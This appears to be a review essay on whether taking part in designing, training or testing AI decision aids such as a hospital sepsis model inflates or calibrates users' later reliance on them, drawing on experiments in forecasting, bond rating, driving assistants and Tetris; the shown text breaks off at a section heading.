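# User involvement in developing AI decision aids and later overreliance on them

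## What counts as involvement, and how overreliance is measured

Sepsis Watch is a machine-learning system that Duke University Hospital introduced to spot sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in adults who come to its emergency department. A team of clinicians proposed developing the model from the hospital's own data. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* reports that clinicians also chose the nurses of the rapid response team to receive the alerts, because experience with an earlier system suggested that front-line staff had grown tired of them. Clinicians kept giving frequent input on the design, according to the interview study *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, and the project team turned a continuous risk score into three brightly coloured categories to make the display easier to read.

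Suppose one of those nurses took part in the design meetings. Months later, the model marks a patient who looks fairly well in the high-risk colour, and the nurse has to decide whether to call the physician. The nurse may know from the design work which kinds of patients trigger false alerts, and hold back. Or the nurse may think well of the model because colleagues' ideas went into it, and call. Both reactions are plausible results of involvement, and when the alert is right, an observer could not tell whether the nurse was influenced by knowledge of the model's errors or by a good opinion of it.

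A decision aid is software that advises a person on a decision the person still makes. Examples include Sepsis Watch, software that shows a loan officer a credit score, and a chatbot that suggests a diagnosis to a doctor. Software that refuses a loan by itself is not a decision aid. Future users often help specify, train, test or customise a decision aid, and organisations then rely on them to catch its mistakes. Finding out whether taking part prepares them to do this requires a record of what they did to the aid and a measure of how they respond when it is wrong, but studies are often vague about both.

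### Forms of involvement

User involvement is any part that future users take in specifying, building, training, testing or customising an aid. Some researchers on business software use "participation" for what users do and "involvement" for how much the system matters to them. *A New Look at the Relationship between User Involvement in Systems Development* (Harris and Weistroffer, 2009), a review of 28 empirical studies, describes this distinction and then drops it. It is safer to define involvement as the activity, because the feelings that come with it are part of what is in dispute. Influence, which is how far the users' input actually changed the aid, is separate, because people can spend weeks in workshops without changing anything.

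User involvement can be roughly ordered by how much influence users have. At the lowest level, users are only told that experts took part. At the next, developers consult users but can ignore their answers. Two published ladders of participation rank involvement by who decides. The one in *Human rights, democracy, and the rule of law assurance framework* (2022) runs from informing people through consulting and partnering to empowering them, while the one in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) runs from consulting to ownership. For decision aids, the middle levels are more technical. Users may choose which inputs the aid uses or which model processes them. Beyond that, they may correct its outputs so that developers can retrain it, or customise it by moving an alert threshold or writing standing instructions for a language model. At the highest level, users build the aid, deciding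 what it should predict, from which data, and when it is good enough to use. The order is only rough because a nurse on a forty-person committee building an aid may have less influence than a nurse who can move a single threshold.

The feeling of control does not track influence very closely. In a 1996 experiment that Harris and Weistroffer summarise, Hunton gave 726 newspaper employees no say in a new system, a chance to voice opinions, a choice among options, or both voice and choice. Average ratings of perceived control were 2.28 with no say, 4.26 with voice, 4.54 with choice and 6.94 with both. The small gap between voice and choice was not statistically significant, so talking did about as much for the sense of control as choosing. (Hunton suspected a flaw in the design: the options were narrow, and the employees who chose among them had no part in drawing them up.)

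In *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?*, Kornowicz and Thommes (2024) offered participants a choice that had no effect on the model. Their 216 British participants judged whether patients had heart disease and whether the home side had won a football match, with advice from a model that used six of the twelve facts on the screen. About half the participants chose whether experts, an algorithm or the two together would select those six facts. The rest were told which of the three had selected them. The researchers actually used the same six facts every time so that every group would get identical advice. Of the choices made, 48% went to the combination, 32% to the experts and 20% to the algorithm. But participants followed the advice about equally whoever had supposedly picked the facts, and being able to choose made no detectable difference. The study therefore provides decent evidence about the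 effect of being offered a choice, but hardly any about the effect of having real influence over the model.

All of these forms of involvement concern the development of the aid rather than control over a single output. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Cheng and Chouldechova (2023) call the latter outcome control, a say in how a model's prediction enters the decision. They contrast it with process control, a say in which inputs and algorithm are used to train the model. A nurse who overrides one alert has outcome control but does not change the model. If developers also retrain the model on a correction, that correction can count as both kinds.

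Evidence about process control (a say in how a model works) does not carry over to outcome control (the power to change its output), or vice versa. In *Creative Drive and Algorithm Aversion* (Gubaydullina, Judek and colleagues, 2021), 157 students chose once, for all ten rounds, whether their pay would depend on their own share-price forecasts or a computer's. Among students with no influence over the computer, 44% chose it. The share was 58% among those who could set how much weight it gave to market sentiment, and 69% among those who could shift each of its forecasts by up to €5. With about fifty students in each group, chance could explain the gap between 44% and 58%. Cheng and Chouldechova found that people were more willing to use a model when they had chosen its training algorithm, but not when they had chosen its inputs, which is also a form of process control. Having both process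 and outcome control had no more effect than having either alone. None of these figures separates out how people responded to wrong advice. The share-price computer made the best possible use of its information, so students who used it more were doing better.

### Trust, reliance and error

Trust is a user's belief, or stated attitude, that an aid will perform well. Reliance is the behaviour of following the aid's advice. Overreliance is following advice that is wrong, and it is measured as the share of wrong advice that users accept. Underreliance is rejecting advice that is right. A nurse who escalates a false alarm because the screen shows high risk has overrelied, and one who dismisses a true alarm has underrelied. A low-risk colour is also advice, so a nurse who does nothing because of it has overrelied if the patient is getting worse without obvious signs.

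Automation bias and complacency are ways people come to overrely on an aid. Automation bias means using an automated cue instead of searching for and weighing information oneself. *User Friendly and Adaptable Discriminative AI* (2023) lists among its causes mental shortcuts, a belief that the machine is superior, and the tendency to put in less effort when several parties do the same work. Complacency means checking an automated system less than its error rate warrants. Neither is the same as overreliance. A doctor may weigh all the evidence carefully and still accept an aid's wrong diagnosis because the case is hard, and a complacent doctor with a good aid may go for weeks without receiving a wrong diagnosis to accept.

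Calibration is the match between a user's trust in an aid and the aid's real accuracy. Discrimination is the share of right advice accepted minus the share of wrong advice accepted. It is 100 points for someone who accepts all the good advice and none of the bad, and zero for someone who accepts both at the same rate. A user who correctly believes that an aid is right 70% of the time has well-calibrated trust but may have no idea which 30% to reject. In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) calculate that if such a user follows 70% of the advice without being able to tell good from bad, they make the right decision in a yes/no task 58% of the time, compared with 70% for someone who accepts everything. Calibrated trust in the aid as a whole therefore doesn't help users catch errors. Trust helps them do so when it varies with the kind of case, high where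 the aid does well and low where it does not.

A trust questionnaire cannot show overreliance for much the same reason. A rating of nine out of ten may be accurate for an excellent aid or badly wrong for a poor one, and it does not record what the user did when the advice was wrong. Stated trust and behaviour can also differ. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) reviews research in which people say they trust a system but do not use it, along with newer evidence of people who call a system untrustworthy but still shift their judgements towards its advice. Schoeffer and colleagues give time pressure as one reason for such gaps.

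Trust ratings sometimes predict behaviour, but they are not enough to measure overreliance. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) had doctors rate their trust in a diagnostic aid after every case. When trust was high, the doctors accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses, against 8% when trust was lower. When trust was low, they rejected 68% of its right diagnoses, against 40% otherwise. The ratings tracked how much advice the doctors took, but the harm from too much or too little trust was visible only when right and wrong advice were counted separately. The older research on involvement mostly lacks such a count. Of the 28 studies that Harris and Weistroffer reviewed, 17 used user satisfaction as a measure of success, and very few looked at output errors or the accuracy of forecasts.

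### The two-step experiment

Researchers usually get that count from a two-step experiment. Participants answer a question themselves, then see the aid's advice and give a final answer, which may be the same as their first. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies with objective measures of appropriate reliance, and 20 of them used this design. In Srinivasan and Thomason's version, each doctor worked through 30 cases. For each one, the doctor chose a diagnosis from a short list, saw the aid's diagnosis with a confidence figure, and chose again. The doctor then learned the correct answer and rated the aid from 0 to 10. The aid was simulated, so the researchers could set how often it was wrong. It was right about 71% of the time.

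Reliance can be measured only when a person's first answer differs from the advice. If the two agree, the person would probably have given the same final answer without the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets out the four possible outcomes when they differ. Someone who was right and gets wrong advice, or who was wrong and gets right advice, can either keep their first answer or change it.

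The switch rate is the share of disagreements in which users drop their own first answer for the aid's. It is easy to compute, but it doesn't show whether users switched when the aid was right. Participants in Kornowicz and Thommes's experiment switched in 44.77% of disagreements. Kornowicz and Thommes didn't examine whether the switches were wise, but their accuracy figures allow the calculation. Participants accepted about 54% of both right and wrong advice on the heart cases, and 38% of right and 37% of wrong advice on the football matches, so they barely distinguished right advice from wrong. They also switched more on the heart cases than on the football matches, even though the model was right in 53% of disagreements on the heart cases and 69% on the football matches.

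Reports from hospitals can have the same gap. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* evaluates a programme in which nurses received sepsis alerts and passed about 55% of them on to physicians. That percentage alone does not show how well, if at all, the nurses filtered the alerts. More generally, Irlenbusch (2026) argues in *Human Trust in AI*, a survey of economic experiments, that nobody can infer calibration from use or acceptance without evidence about how good the system is.

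Studies do not always count the same cases as overreliance. Some researchers, including Srinivasan and Thomason, count only cases where the wrong advice contradicted the user's first answer. An older approach, which Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, also counts users who were already wrong before they saw the wrong advice, so it mixes deference to the AI with users' own mistakes. Any comparison of rates from the two kinds of study should note this difference.

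The studies also differ from real work. Participants in 20 of the 22 studies in that review were novices. Schoeffer and colleagues add that people may stick to a first answer once they have given it, and that many real decisions have no unaided first answer. For example, a nurse who sees the coloured category before seeing the patient forms no unaided opinion first. If anything, the two-step design probably makes people look more independent than they are on the ward.

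### One set of data, two readings

Take a yes/no task, in which rejecting wrong advice gives the right answer. (With three possible diagnoses, a doctor can reject a wrong one and land on another wrong one.) Let p be the aid's accuracy. The final decision is right when the user accepts right advice or rejects wrong advice, so:

Accuracy = p × (share of right advice accepted) + (1 − p) × (1 − share of wrong advice accepted)

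This restates an identity from Schoeffer and colleagues, in which final accuracy is the sum of correct adherence and correct overriding. Suppose, with invented numbers, that involvement raises users' acceptance of right advice from 70% to 90% and of wrong advice from 50% to 70%, while the aid itself stays the same. Discrimination stays at 20 points, so users accept more advice but are no better at telling good advice from bad. With p = 0.8, accuracy still rises from 66% (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.5) to 78% (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3).

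| Accuracy of the aid (p) | Accuracy of final decisions before involvement | After involvement | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 66% | 78% | +12 points |
| 0.5 | 60% | 60% | none |
| 0.3 | 56% | 48% | −8 points |

In general, if both acceptance rates rise by k, accuracy changes by k × (2p − 1), which is a gain if the aid is right more than half the time and a loss if it is right less often. Schoeffer and colleagues consider only aids that beat chance, and a hospital would be unlikely to keep one that was right 30% of the time. But an aid that is right 80% of the time overall can easily be right only 30% of the time on some cases, such as a type of patient who was rare in the training data. A human check is most useful in those cases, and users who have become more compliant do worse on them than before.

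At p = 0.8, an evaluator could correctly report a clear success because, in 1,000 decisions, users now reject 80 pieces of right advice, down from 240. Someone worried about safety could just as correctly point out that users now accept 140 pieces of wrong advice, up from 100. Accuracy has risen twelve points to 78%, which is still below the 80% that the aid would reach with nobody checking it. If accepting a piece of wrong advice does more than four times the damage of rejecting a piece of right advice, the change does more harm than good despite the gain in accuracy.

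In real projects, involvement may also change p, which the example leaves out. The benefits that Harris and Weistroffer take from earlier work include more accurate requirements and users who understand the system better. More accurate requirements would improve the aid, and better understanding would improve users' discrimination between right and wrong advice. A hospital that compares results before and after a co-design project cannot easily separate these effects from a greater readiness to agree with the aid. An experiment can separate them if it holds the aid fixed and counts agreement with right and wrong advice separately.

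There are three competing views of how involvement affects the two acceptance rates. The first is that involvement calibrates trust, because people who have seen an aid being developed learn where it fails, and so accept less of its wrong advice without accepting less of its right advice. The second is that involvement inflates trust, so that users accept the aid's wrong advice along with its right advice. In this view, the cause is either an illusion of control (an expectation of success higher than the facts warrant, which active involvement produces) or psychological ownership (the feeling that the aid is one's own). The third is that involvement corrects underuse, because people with algorithm aversion (a reluctance to use an algorithm even when it outperforms them) accept more right advice once they have had a say, and this gain outweighs the extra errors.

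## The view that involvement calibrates trust

Software researchers have long expected users who take part in a project to understand the system more accurately, not just to like it more. *User Involvement and MIS Success* (Ives and Olson, 1984) reviewed the research on company information systems and judged it too weak to demonstrate any benefit convincingly, but its account of the possible benefits was influential. According to the summary of that account in *User Participation in Contemporary IS Development* (McLeod, MacDonell and Doolin, 2007), participation gives developers more accurate requirements, and gives users a better understanding of the system and realistic expectations of it. It also fosters feelings of ownership, which proponents of a rival view blame for overreliance.

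Realistic expectations are close to what researchers now call calibrated trust. Ginzberg (1981), in *Early Diagnosis of MIS Implementation Failure*, followed projects over time and found that users with realistic expectations before a system arrived were later more satisfied with it and used it more. Satisfaction and use do not measure whether those users were better at spotting the system's errors.

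The idea is most ambitious in participatory design, a way of building systems that grew out of efforts to make Scandinavian workplaces more democratic. In *A Critical Evaluation of User Participation Research*, Mao and Markus (2004) write that its practitioners aim for mutual learning, in which users teach developers about the job and developers teach users what the technology can do, often using a prototype. Similar hopes now appear in official advice on AI. For *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025) read 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations outside the private sector. They found five expected benefits of involving stakeholders, including greater understanding and trust, and better anticipation of risks.

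Reports from participatory projects tend to count any rise in trust as a success. *Beyond Abstract Compliance* (2026) cites several studies as evidence that co-design builds trust, and argues that developers cannot add trust after an AI system is in use. *The Right to AI* (2025) describes WeBuildAI, a project in which donors, volunteers, staff and recipient organisations designed an algorithm for allocating donations. Participants said they trusted the process more and understood it better. In *The Shape of Agency* (2024), three researchers who had been reluctant to work with AI were much more open to it after a co-design session. But these reports don't distinguish calibrated trust from inflated trust, so anyone defending the calibration view has to show that participants also got better at telling good advice from bad.

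### How taking part could help

Involvement could calibrate trust by teaching participants which data and rules the aid uses. Suppose a nurse on the design team for a sepsis model learns that the training data include very few patients who take drugs that suppress fever. The nurse can infer that the model may rate such patients as healthier than they are. When the model rates one of them as low risk, the nurse examines the patient anyway, while a colleague who has seen only the model's ratings has no reason to single that patient out. If involvement works like this, participants should accept less wrong advice about patients of that kind and just as much right advice about everyone else. A general increase in use of the aid would not be evidence that it does.

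Participants can also help developers remove faults before release. A nurse may know that staff enter temperatures an hour late on busy nights, and developers who learn this can allow for the model's stale readings. *Co-Producing AI* (2025) cites studies from fields including logistics, agriculture and clinical decision support which suggest that frontline users uncover risks that developers alone may not see. Fixing such faults should make the aid more accurate, which would justify some extra trust. Users' discrimination between correct and incorrect advice should also improve if the fixes remove errors they would have missed, because the remaining errors are easier to notice.

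Testing also shows participants the aid's errors first-hand. Someone who has watched the model confidently flag a healthy patient, and then learned the right answer, should be warier with the next similar patient. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that participants relied heavily on language models from the first trial (83% in one experiment) and adjusted to a model's real reliability when they got feedback on the right answers. The paper concluded that people need to see failures in this way before they rely on a model less. Even with feedback, participants who had been unsure of their own answer followed an unhelpful model 61% of the time.

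People rely less on a bad model when they trust it less overall. If testing an aid also helps them tell its good advice from its bad, they should reject more advice in the kinds of case where they saw it fail and keep accepting it elsewhere. *To Err Is AI!* (2024) describes an attempt to achieve this by having people debug an AI system, in the hope that examining its performance critically would help them judge its advice case by case. Instead, participants relied on the system less afterwards, possibly because they had seen its weaknesses early. This result suggests that seeing errors changes how much people rely on an aid more readily than it teaches them which advice to reject.

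### Early evidence from decision-support software

The most encouraging early finding comes from a business game in which participants forecast the results of their own simulated firms (Kasper, 1985, *The Effect of User-Developed DDS Applications of Forecasting Decision-Making Performance*). Those who built their own decision-support models made significantly better forecasts than those who did not. This could mean that builders understand their tools, or that building a model makes people think harder about how their firm works. A cleaner test would give some participants a model that someone else had built.

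McGill's *The Application Development Process* found that end users performed better with an application they had developed themselves than they would have with another end user's, and were also more satisfied with it. Building an application seems to teach people how to work with it, but it may not teach them how good it is. *User developed applications and information systems success*, by McGill and Hobbs, found no relationship between builders' opinions of their systems' quality and the opinions of independent experts. This weakens the case that involvement calibrates trust, since building is the deepest form of involvement.

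Managers who helped design a system for strategic decisions did less well than Kasper's model builders. King and Rodriguez (1981), in *Participative Design of Strategic Decision Support Systems*, collected data before, during and after the system's introduction. Participation had some effect on the managers' attitudes, but no measurable effect on how much they used the system, and their decisions were no better. The purposes they used it for were related to the suggestions they had made during design, so their input seems to have mattered to them. A single null result does not rule out a modest benefit, but it does not support the calibration view either.

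In *User participation in decision support systems development* (2004), Lynch and Gregor studied the development of 38 decision-support systems for Australian agriculture. They found that how much users influenced the design was an important part of the link between participation and outcome. Influence depended on both the type and the depth of participation. According to Harris and Weistroffer, all but one of the high-impact systems had user influence, and all the low-impact ones had little or no user participation. Lynch reports a similar pattern across 66 systems in *Intelligent support systems in agriculture*.

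"Impact" here meant units sold and market share, which don't show whether farmers who bought a program followed its bad advice. More than half of the low-impact systems were technically reasonable, so leaving users out seems to have lost developers customers more than it lowered quality. The evidence also came mainly from interviews with managers and developers, who may have remembered more consultation on the projects that went well.

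User influence can even make an aid worse. Lawrence, Goodwin and Fildes (2002), in *Influence of user participation on DSS use and decision accuracy*, let some users of a forecasting system choose its model and the look of its screen, and gave other users the best model automatically. Users with a choice picked a poor model about half the time, yet they were much more satisfied with their model's forecasts and changed only 15.6% of them, while users with no say changed 36.6%. If choosing a model had taught people its weaknesses, those who chose badly should have corrected many of its forecasts. Users who picked a nearly optimal model did far better than those with no say, perhaps because they left good forecasts alone. Overall, though, the final forecasts of users with a choice were slightly less accurate.

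Wider research on information systems tends toward the same conclusion. He and King (2008), in *The Role of User Participation in Information Systems Development*, combined 82 studies and found that participation brought small to moderate benefits, which were stronger for attitudes and behaviour than for productivity. They advise projects that want productivity to use participation to teach developers about the work, which aims to improve the system rather than users' ability to judge it.

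### The mock-training study

Mahmood, Ajaykumar and Huang (2021), in *How Mock Model Training Enhances User Perceptions of AI Systems*, studied people who handle training data before they encounter the AI. Their 35 participants, aged 18 to 35, had little experience of self-driving cars. The researchers first had each participant review the images behind a ready-trained driving assistant, which served as a baseline, and then asked them to train four others, in varying order, by labelling images.

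For one assistant, participants picked out images that contained a stop sign, a pedestrian or one of four other things, as in a web security check. For another, they also drew a box around each object. For the other two, they decided for themselves what was relevant in each image and typed its name, and for one of these they also drew a box around it. After each task they rated how comfortable they would be with a car that used the assistant and how capable it would be. They also estimated how well it would identify objects in 14 images, two of which showed road signs outside the six preset categories.

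Participants thought most highly of the assistant for which they had both chosen the objects and drawn the boxes, and 51% said they would trust it most of the five. On a scale from 0 to 1, their comfort with it was 0.10 higher than with the baseline, and the capability they expected of it was 0.09 higher. When participants chose the objects but drew no boxes, comfort was only 0.02 higher than the baseline and expected capability was 0.02 lower. On the two unusual signs, confidence rose by 18 percentage points for the assistant trained with both chosen objects and boxes, and fell by about 3 points for the one trained with boxes on the set categories.

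The study's strongest evidence for the calibration view is the gap on the unusual signs. The set categories left out no-left-turn and pedestrian-crossing signs, whereas people who chose freely could label anything, so they could reasonably expect more of the assistant they had trained. Mahmood and colleagues suggest that such exercises may help people form accurate mental models of an AI and keep their trust at an appropriate level.

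The data do not show that involvement calibrates trust. Participants rated the assistants before interacting with them, and without figures for the assistants' accuracy, nobody can tell whether an extra 18 points of confidence was too much or too little. Choosing objects and drawing boxes was probably also the most work, and people may simply think better of something they have worked on. The researchers measured trust with a single questionnaire item, which they acknowledge as a limitation. Trust can also differ from reliance. The students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), for example, trusted human experts more than AI systems but relied more on the AI, which was always available and did not judge them.

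### Knowing how an aid works and knowing when it fails

Even a participant who learns a lot about how developers built an aid may not know when it will fail. The nurse who knows about the fever-suppressing drugs can watch for patients who take them. But a machine-learning model also makes mistakes on ordinary patients, for reasons that nobody wrote into a specification, and she can't predict those from what she knows about the training data. Most participants also learn less than this nurse did. McLeod and colleagues note that users usually help define the problem and the requirements, and later test and install the system, but seldom take part in technical design or coding. Kallina and colleagues cite an analysis of 80 research articles on software projects with outside stakeholders, most of which gave those stakeholders no power over the core objectives.

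Repairs create another difficulty, because developers fix the faults that participants already know about. Suppose an aid for a yes/no task gives 1,000 pieces of advice, 200 of them wrong (the numbers are invented). Participants accept all the right advice, recognise 150 of the errors and accept the other 50, which is 25% of the wrong advice. They report the 150 errors, and the developers remove them all. The aid is now wrong only 50 times, but participants accept all 50 errors, so their overreliance rises from 25% to 100%, though they make 50 wrong decisions either way. The repair is still worth making, because it protects colleagues who would not have spotted the 150 errors.

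A more accurate aid also gives people fewer errors to practise on. Someone who tests 50 typical cases will see about ten errors if the aid is wrong one time in five. If it is wrong one time in fifty, the tester can expect to see one error and has a 36% chance of seeing none.

Defenders of participation reasonably reply that users should test the aid on hard cases with known answers, not on typical ones. In a well-run project, users would look for failures this way, much as flight instructors can stage automation failures. It then matters much less that errors are rare in daily use.

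This reply probably makes the view defensible, but it also narrows it, because participation often leaves out failure testing. Harris and Weistroffer describe a survey of 151 development projects by McKeen and Guimaraes, who recommended that users always take part in activities such as setting requirements and designing screens, but in system testing only when the system is highly complex. McKeen and Guimaraes chose these activities for their link with user satisfaction. Kallina and colleagues surveyed and interviewed AI practitioners and found that the main reasons for involving stakeholders were commercial, such as customer value and compliance. A company with those priorities has little reason to have users examine its product's failures.

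People can also do failure testing without having helped with the design. A hospital could give the same afternoon of hard cases to nurses who had never been to a design meeting. If those nurses later rejected as much of the model's wrong advice as the nurses on the design team did, and no more of its correct advice, the benefit would come from the testing rather than from involvement in the design.

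## The view that involvement inflates trust

According to the inflation view, people trust an aid more because they helped to make it, whether or not they learned where it fails. Several well-known psychological effects could produce this result. It is harder to say whether they do so with decision aids, because most of the relevant experiments measured people's confidence or satisfaction rather than how they responded to wrong advice.

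### Why taking part might raise trust

The psychologist Ellen Langer described the illusion of control in 1975. Taking an active part improves a person's chances in a game of skill, and Langer argued that people carry this expectation over to situations that depend at least partly on luck, especially when they involve choice, competition or active participation. In one experiment, office workers who had picked their own lottery ticket wanted more than four times as much money to sell it as workers who had been assigned one, though every ticket was equally likely to win.

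Choosing the inputs for a sepsis model is also a form of active participation. A nurse who chooses them may expect the model to do better as a result, even with no way of knowing which inputs are best. But building a model, unlike playing a lottery, involves skill. Good inputs improve the model, so the nurse's confidence is an illusion only to the extent that it exceeds the real improvement.

People tend to value things more highly when they have made them themselves. Norton, Mochon and Ariely called this the "IKEA effect", after the company whose customers assemble their own furniture. Participants in their experiments folded origami that other people considered almost worthless, yet they offered nearly as much for it as others offered for origami by experts. Someone who has labelled training data or written standing instructions for a chatbot may overrate the result in the same way. They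 need not be mistaken about any particular error to think the whole aid is better than it is, and this general overrating gives them no reason to reject one piece of advice rather than another. McGill and Hobbs found that builders' opinions of their own systems bore no relation to experts' opinions, which is consistent with this explanation.

People can feel psychological ownership of something they did not make. Pierce and colleagues described this feeling in 1991 in research on employee-owned companies, and Dalangin, Gordon and Roy (2024) apply the theory to AI in *Positive Interactions With Intelligent Technology Through Psychological Ownership*. They write that the feeling develops through controlling a thing, knowing it closely and investing oneself in it, and that people then value the thing more and treat it as an extension of themselves. A nurse who feels this way about a sepsis model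 may take a false alert as a personal criticism and look for an excuse for it. However, the calibration view also relies on close knowledge. The people who feel the most ownership may also know the most about the aid's faults, and a questionnaire about ownership cannot separate the feeling from the knowledge.

Effort already spent may have a similar effect. Festinger's 1957 theory of cognitive dissonance says that people find it uncomfortable to hold two inconsistent beliefs and try to remove the inconsistency. Someone who gave up their evenings to work on a model would be uncomfortable concluding that it is poor, and because they can't get the evenings back, their opinion of the model is easier to change. Arkes and Blumer (1985) suggested that people stick with something they have invested in to avoid looking wasteful. In both cases people think well of the aid because of the work they put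 in, which is weak evidence of its accuracy.

These explanations lead to different predictions. If people justify their effort, hours of tedious labelling should raise trust even when the labellers have no say. An illusion of control should appear even after a quick choice that takes no effort. In Mahmood and colleagues' study of driving assistants, choosing the objects hardly raised comfort unless participants also drew the boxes, so choice alone was apparently not enough. The difference matters to an organisation worried about inflated trust, because the first explanation is a reason to spare users tedious work and the second is a reason to avoid token choices. In most real projects the people with the most say also do the most work, so those projects cannot show which explanation is right.

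### Confidence in planning models

Some of the earliest evidence comes from studies of what-if analysis, in which a planner types possible decisions into a model of a business, often a spreadsheet, and the computer predicts the results. Davis and Kottemann (1994) tested it in two experiments on production planning, where participants set output and staffing levels over several periods. In the first, 45 managers did no better with what-if analysis than without it, but they thought it made them significantly more effective. They kept overrating it even when they got feedback on the results of their decisions.

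The second experiment compared what-if analysis with a simple but powerful formula for making the same decisions. The 52 MBA students overestimated the value of what-if analysis relative to the formula, although feedback reduced the error this time. Similarly, Kottemann, Davis and Remus, also in 1994, found that among 26 MBA students, those who used what-if analysis rated their own ability and performance more highly than those who didn't, but performed no differently.

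These planners could not overrely on what-if analysis in the strict sense, because it does not recommend anything. The planner proposes a decision and the model predicts the result. The likelier harm was underreliance on better tools. Davis, Kotteman and colleagues (1996) warn in *Overconfidence in What-if Analysis* that people who overrate the method may use it instead of more effective tools, such as the formula.

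It is also unclear whether active participation made the planners overconfident. Davis and colleagues offer a rival explanation, based on research showing that people judge an event more likely when they can imagine it easily. A planner who runs many scenarios sees some succeed, which makes success easier to imagine. The planners who used what-if analysis also spent longer on the task, and the experiments could not separate the effects of typing in the scenarios and looking at the results on their confidence.

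Davis and colleagues proposed an experiment to test whether active involvement or imagination inflates users' confidence in a model. All participants would see the inputs for ten scenarios, but only some would type them into the model. Within each group, only some would see the predicted outcomes. If active involvement inflates confidence, typing should raise it even among people who never see an outcome. If imagination is responsible, seeing outcomes should raise it even among people who only read the inputs. The second result would be better for design teams, who could keep users involved and show them more scenarios that end badly.

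Kahai, Solieri and Felo (1998), in *Active Involvement, Familiarity, Framing, and the Illusion of Control*, came closer to the kind of involvement at issue here, because some participants in their laboratory experiment helped to build the model. Active involvement in building the model and entering the data inflated expectations of success. So did familiarity with the decision and with running the model, and wording of the problem that nudged people towards the theoretically correct option.

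The participants who expected more success were more satisfied, in a better mood and less inclined to think further before making the final decision. This last finding is the study's closest link to overreliance, because a user who stops thinking early has less chance of noticing that the output is wrong. When confident participants did want to do more work, they tended to prefer refining the model they already had to building another. That could hide serious mistakes. For example, a nurse could spend weeks adjusting the alert threshold of a sepsis model without asking whether the developers trained it on the right patients.

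Yet Kahai and colleagues found no association between these differences in expectations and how well participants made decisions. Perhaps more thinking would not have helped, or perhaps the model seldom made errors that more thinking would have revealed. Overall performance is consistent with either explanation. To tell them apart, an experimenter would have to plant errors in the model's output and see who noticed.

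### Training an AI to play Tetris

Dalangin and colleagues gave each of about 350 people, recruited online, a small part in training an actual AI to play Tetris, a puzzle game in which falling blocks have to form complete rows. Each time the AI placed a block, the participant could press a key to encourage or discourage the move, and the software adjusted the 47 weights that determined the AI's moves. Participants had up to 20 minutes and could speed up the game at any time to see how the AI was doing. They also trained an AI for an unfamiliar, harder version in which the blocks had to form complete columns. Afterwards the researchers had each AI play 1,000 random blocks and calculated its average score per block.

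Before the training, participants rated the trustworthiness of AI in general from 1 to 5, and afterwards they rated their own AI on the same scale. The researchers took the difference as the improvement in trust. It correlated with satisfaction (0.50 for ordinary Tetris and 0.66 for the column version) but not with the AI's score. The abstract describes this as satisfaction during training, but the question asked about the AI's final performance, so the improvement in trust was related to how well participants thought their AI played.

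The apparent inflation of trust may come from the study's design, which made a closer match between trust and performance nearly impossible. Dalangin and colleagues deliberately put most of the knowledge of the game into the AI beforehand. They call such a system "pre-cooked" and compare it to a meal kit, which comes out much the same unless the cook does something drastic. Good Tetris players did not train better AIs than poor players did. When all the AIs play about equally well, participants' trust can't track the differences between them. Participants also never saw the 1,000-piece test and could judge the AIs only from their own previews.

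Dalangin and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot be sure the training caused the effects, because the study has no group that used an AI without training it. The trust measure adds to the problem, since many people would presumably trust a program that stacks blocks more than they trust AI in general, whoever had trained it.

Participants also said whether they would rather use their own AI or a pre-trained one, and the researchers treated preferring one's own AI as a sign of psychological ownership. In ordinary Tetris, trust rose by 1.24 points among people who preferred their own AI and by 0.53 among the rest. In the column version, it rose by 0.70 points in the first group and fell by 0.41 in the second. The two groups had given similar amounts of feedback, and their AIs had similar scores. These results are compatible with ownership raising trust, but people who trust their AI for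 any other reason will also prefer to keep it.

The same figures weakly suggest that participants matched their trust to the AI's quality. The knowledge built into the AI suited ordinary Tetris better than the column version, and trust improved less in the column version whichever AI people preferred. Participants may have noticed that the AI was weaker in that version, or they may just have found the game frustrating.

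Dalangin and colleagues recommend pre-cooked systems because users can take part and come to trust the system more without affecting its performance much. This appeals to a company with a good product that customers are slow to adopt. A hospital that depends on its nurses to catch errors should be more wary, since the same technique could raise trust in a poor product.

### When users choose the model or its inputs

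In Lawrence and colleagues' forecasting experiment, some users had real control over their aid because they chose its model. They could test the models first, but often chose poorly. The comparison group had the best model selected automatically, and the researchers told them why this was an advantage. Each forecast then appeared as a point on a graph, which users could accept or move with the mouse. Having a choice improved users' opinion of the forecasts but not of the software, which both groups rated similarly for usefulness and ease of use.

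Users who could choose their model left far more forecasts unchanged, which could mean they deferred to the model they had chosen. But they may instead have picked the model whose forecasts already looked right to them, and so had little to change. In that case, users who accepted a wrong forecast did so because it matched their own mistaken judgment, not because they deferred to the model.

In a similar case, Kachelmeier and Messier (1990) asked 152 auditors to decide how many items of a company's supplies to check, and some had to use an official formula that required their own estimates as inputs. The results suggested that these auditors worked backwards, choosing a sample size and then entering estimates that would produce it. They controlled only the inputs to a single decision and had no part in developing the formula. Still, anyone who later saw their work might have taken the formula's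 result as independent support for the auditor's judgment.

Two studies of bond ratings, which grade how likely a borrower is to repay its debts, measured reliance itself. Whitecotton and Butler (1998) let some of their 112 students choose the information an aid would use. These students relied on its advice more than students who were given the best available aid, even though their choices had made its predictions less accurate. Kaplan, Reneau and Whitecotton (2001) likewise found that, among 61 master's students, those involved in developing the aid relied on it more. The size of the effect depended on locus of control, which is whether people believe their own actions or outside forces determine what happens to them.

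Whitecotton and Butler's result is probably the best evidence for the inflation view, since people relied on an aid more when it warranted less reliance. Kaplan and colleagues also tested 91 professional auditors, who relied on the aid less when they knew how accurate its predictions were, perhaps because the figure reminded them that it was sometimes wrong. The two experiments suggest that having a say in the design can increase reliance, while information about accuracy can reduce it. But both findings concern overall reliance and don't separate acceptance of right advice from acceptance of wrong advice.

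### A worse aid and a weaker check

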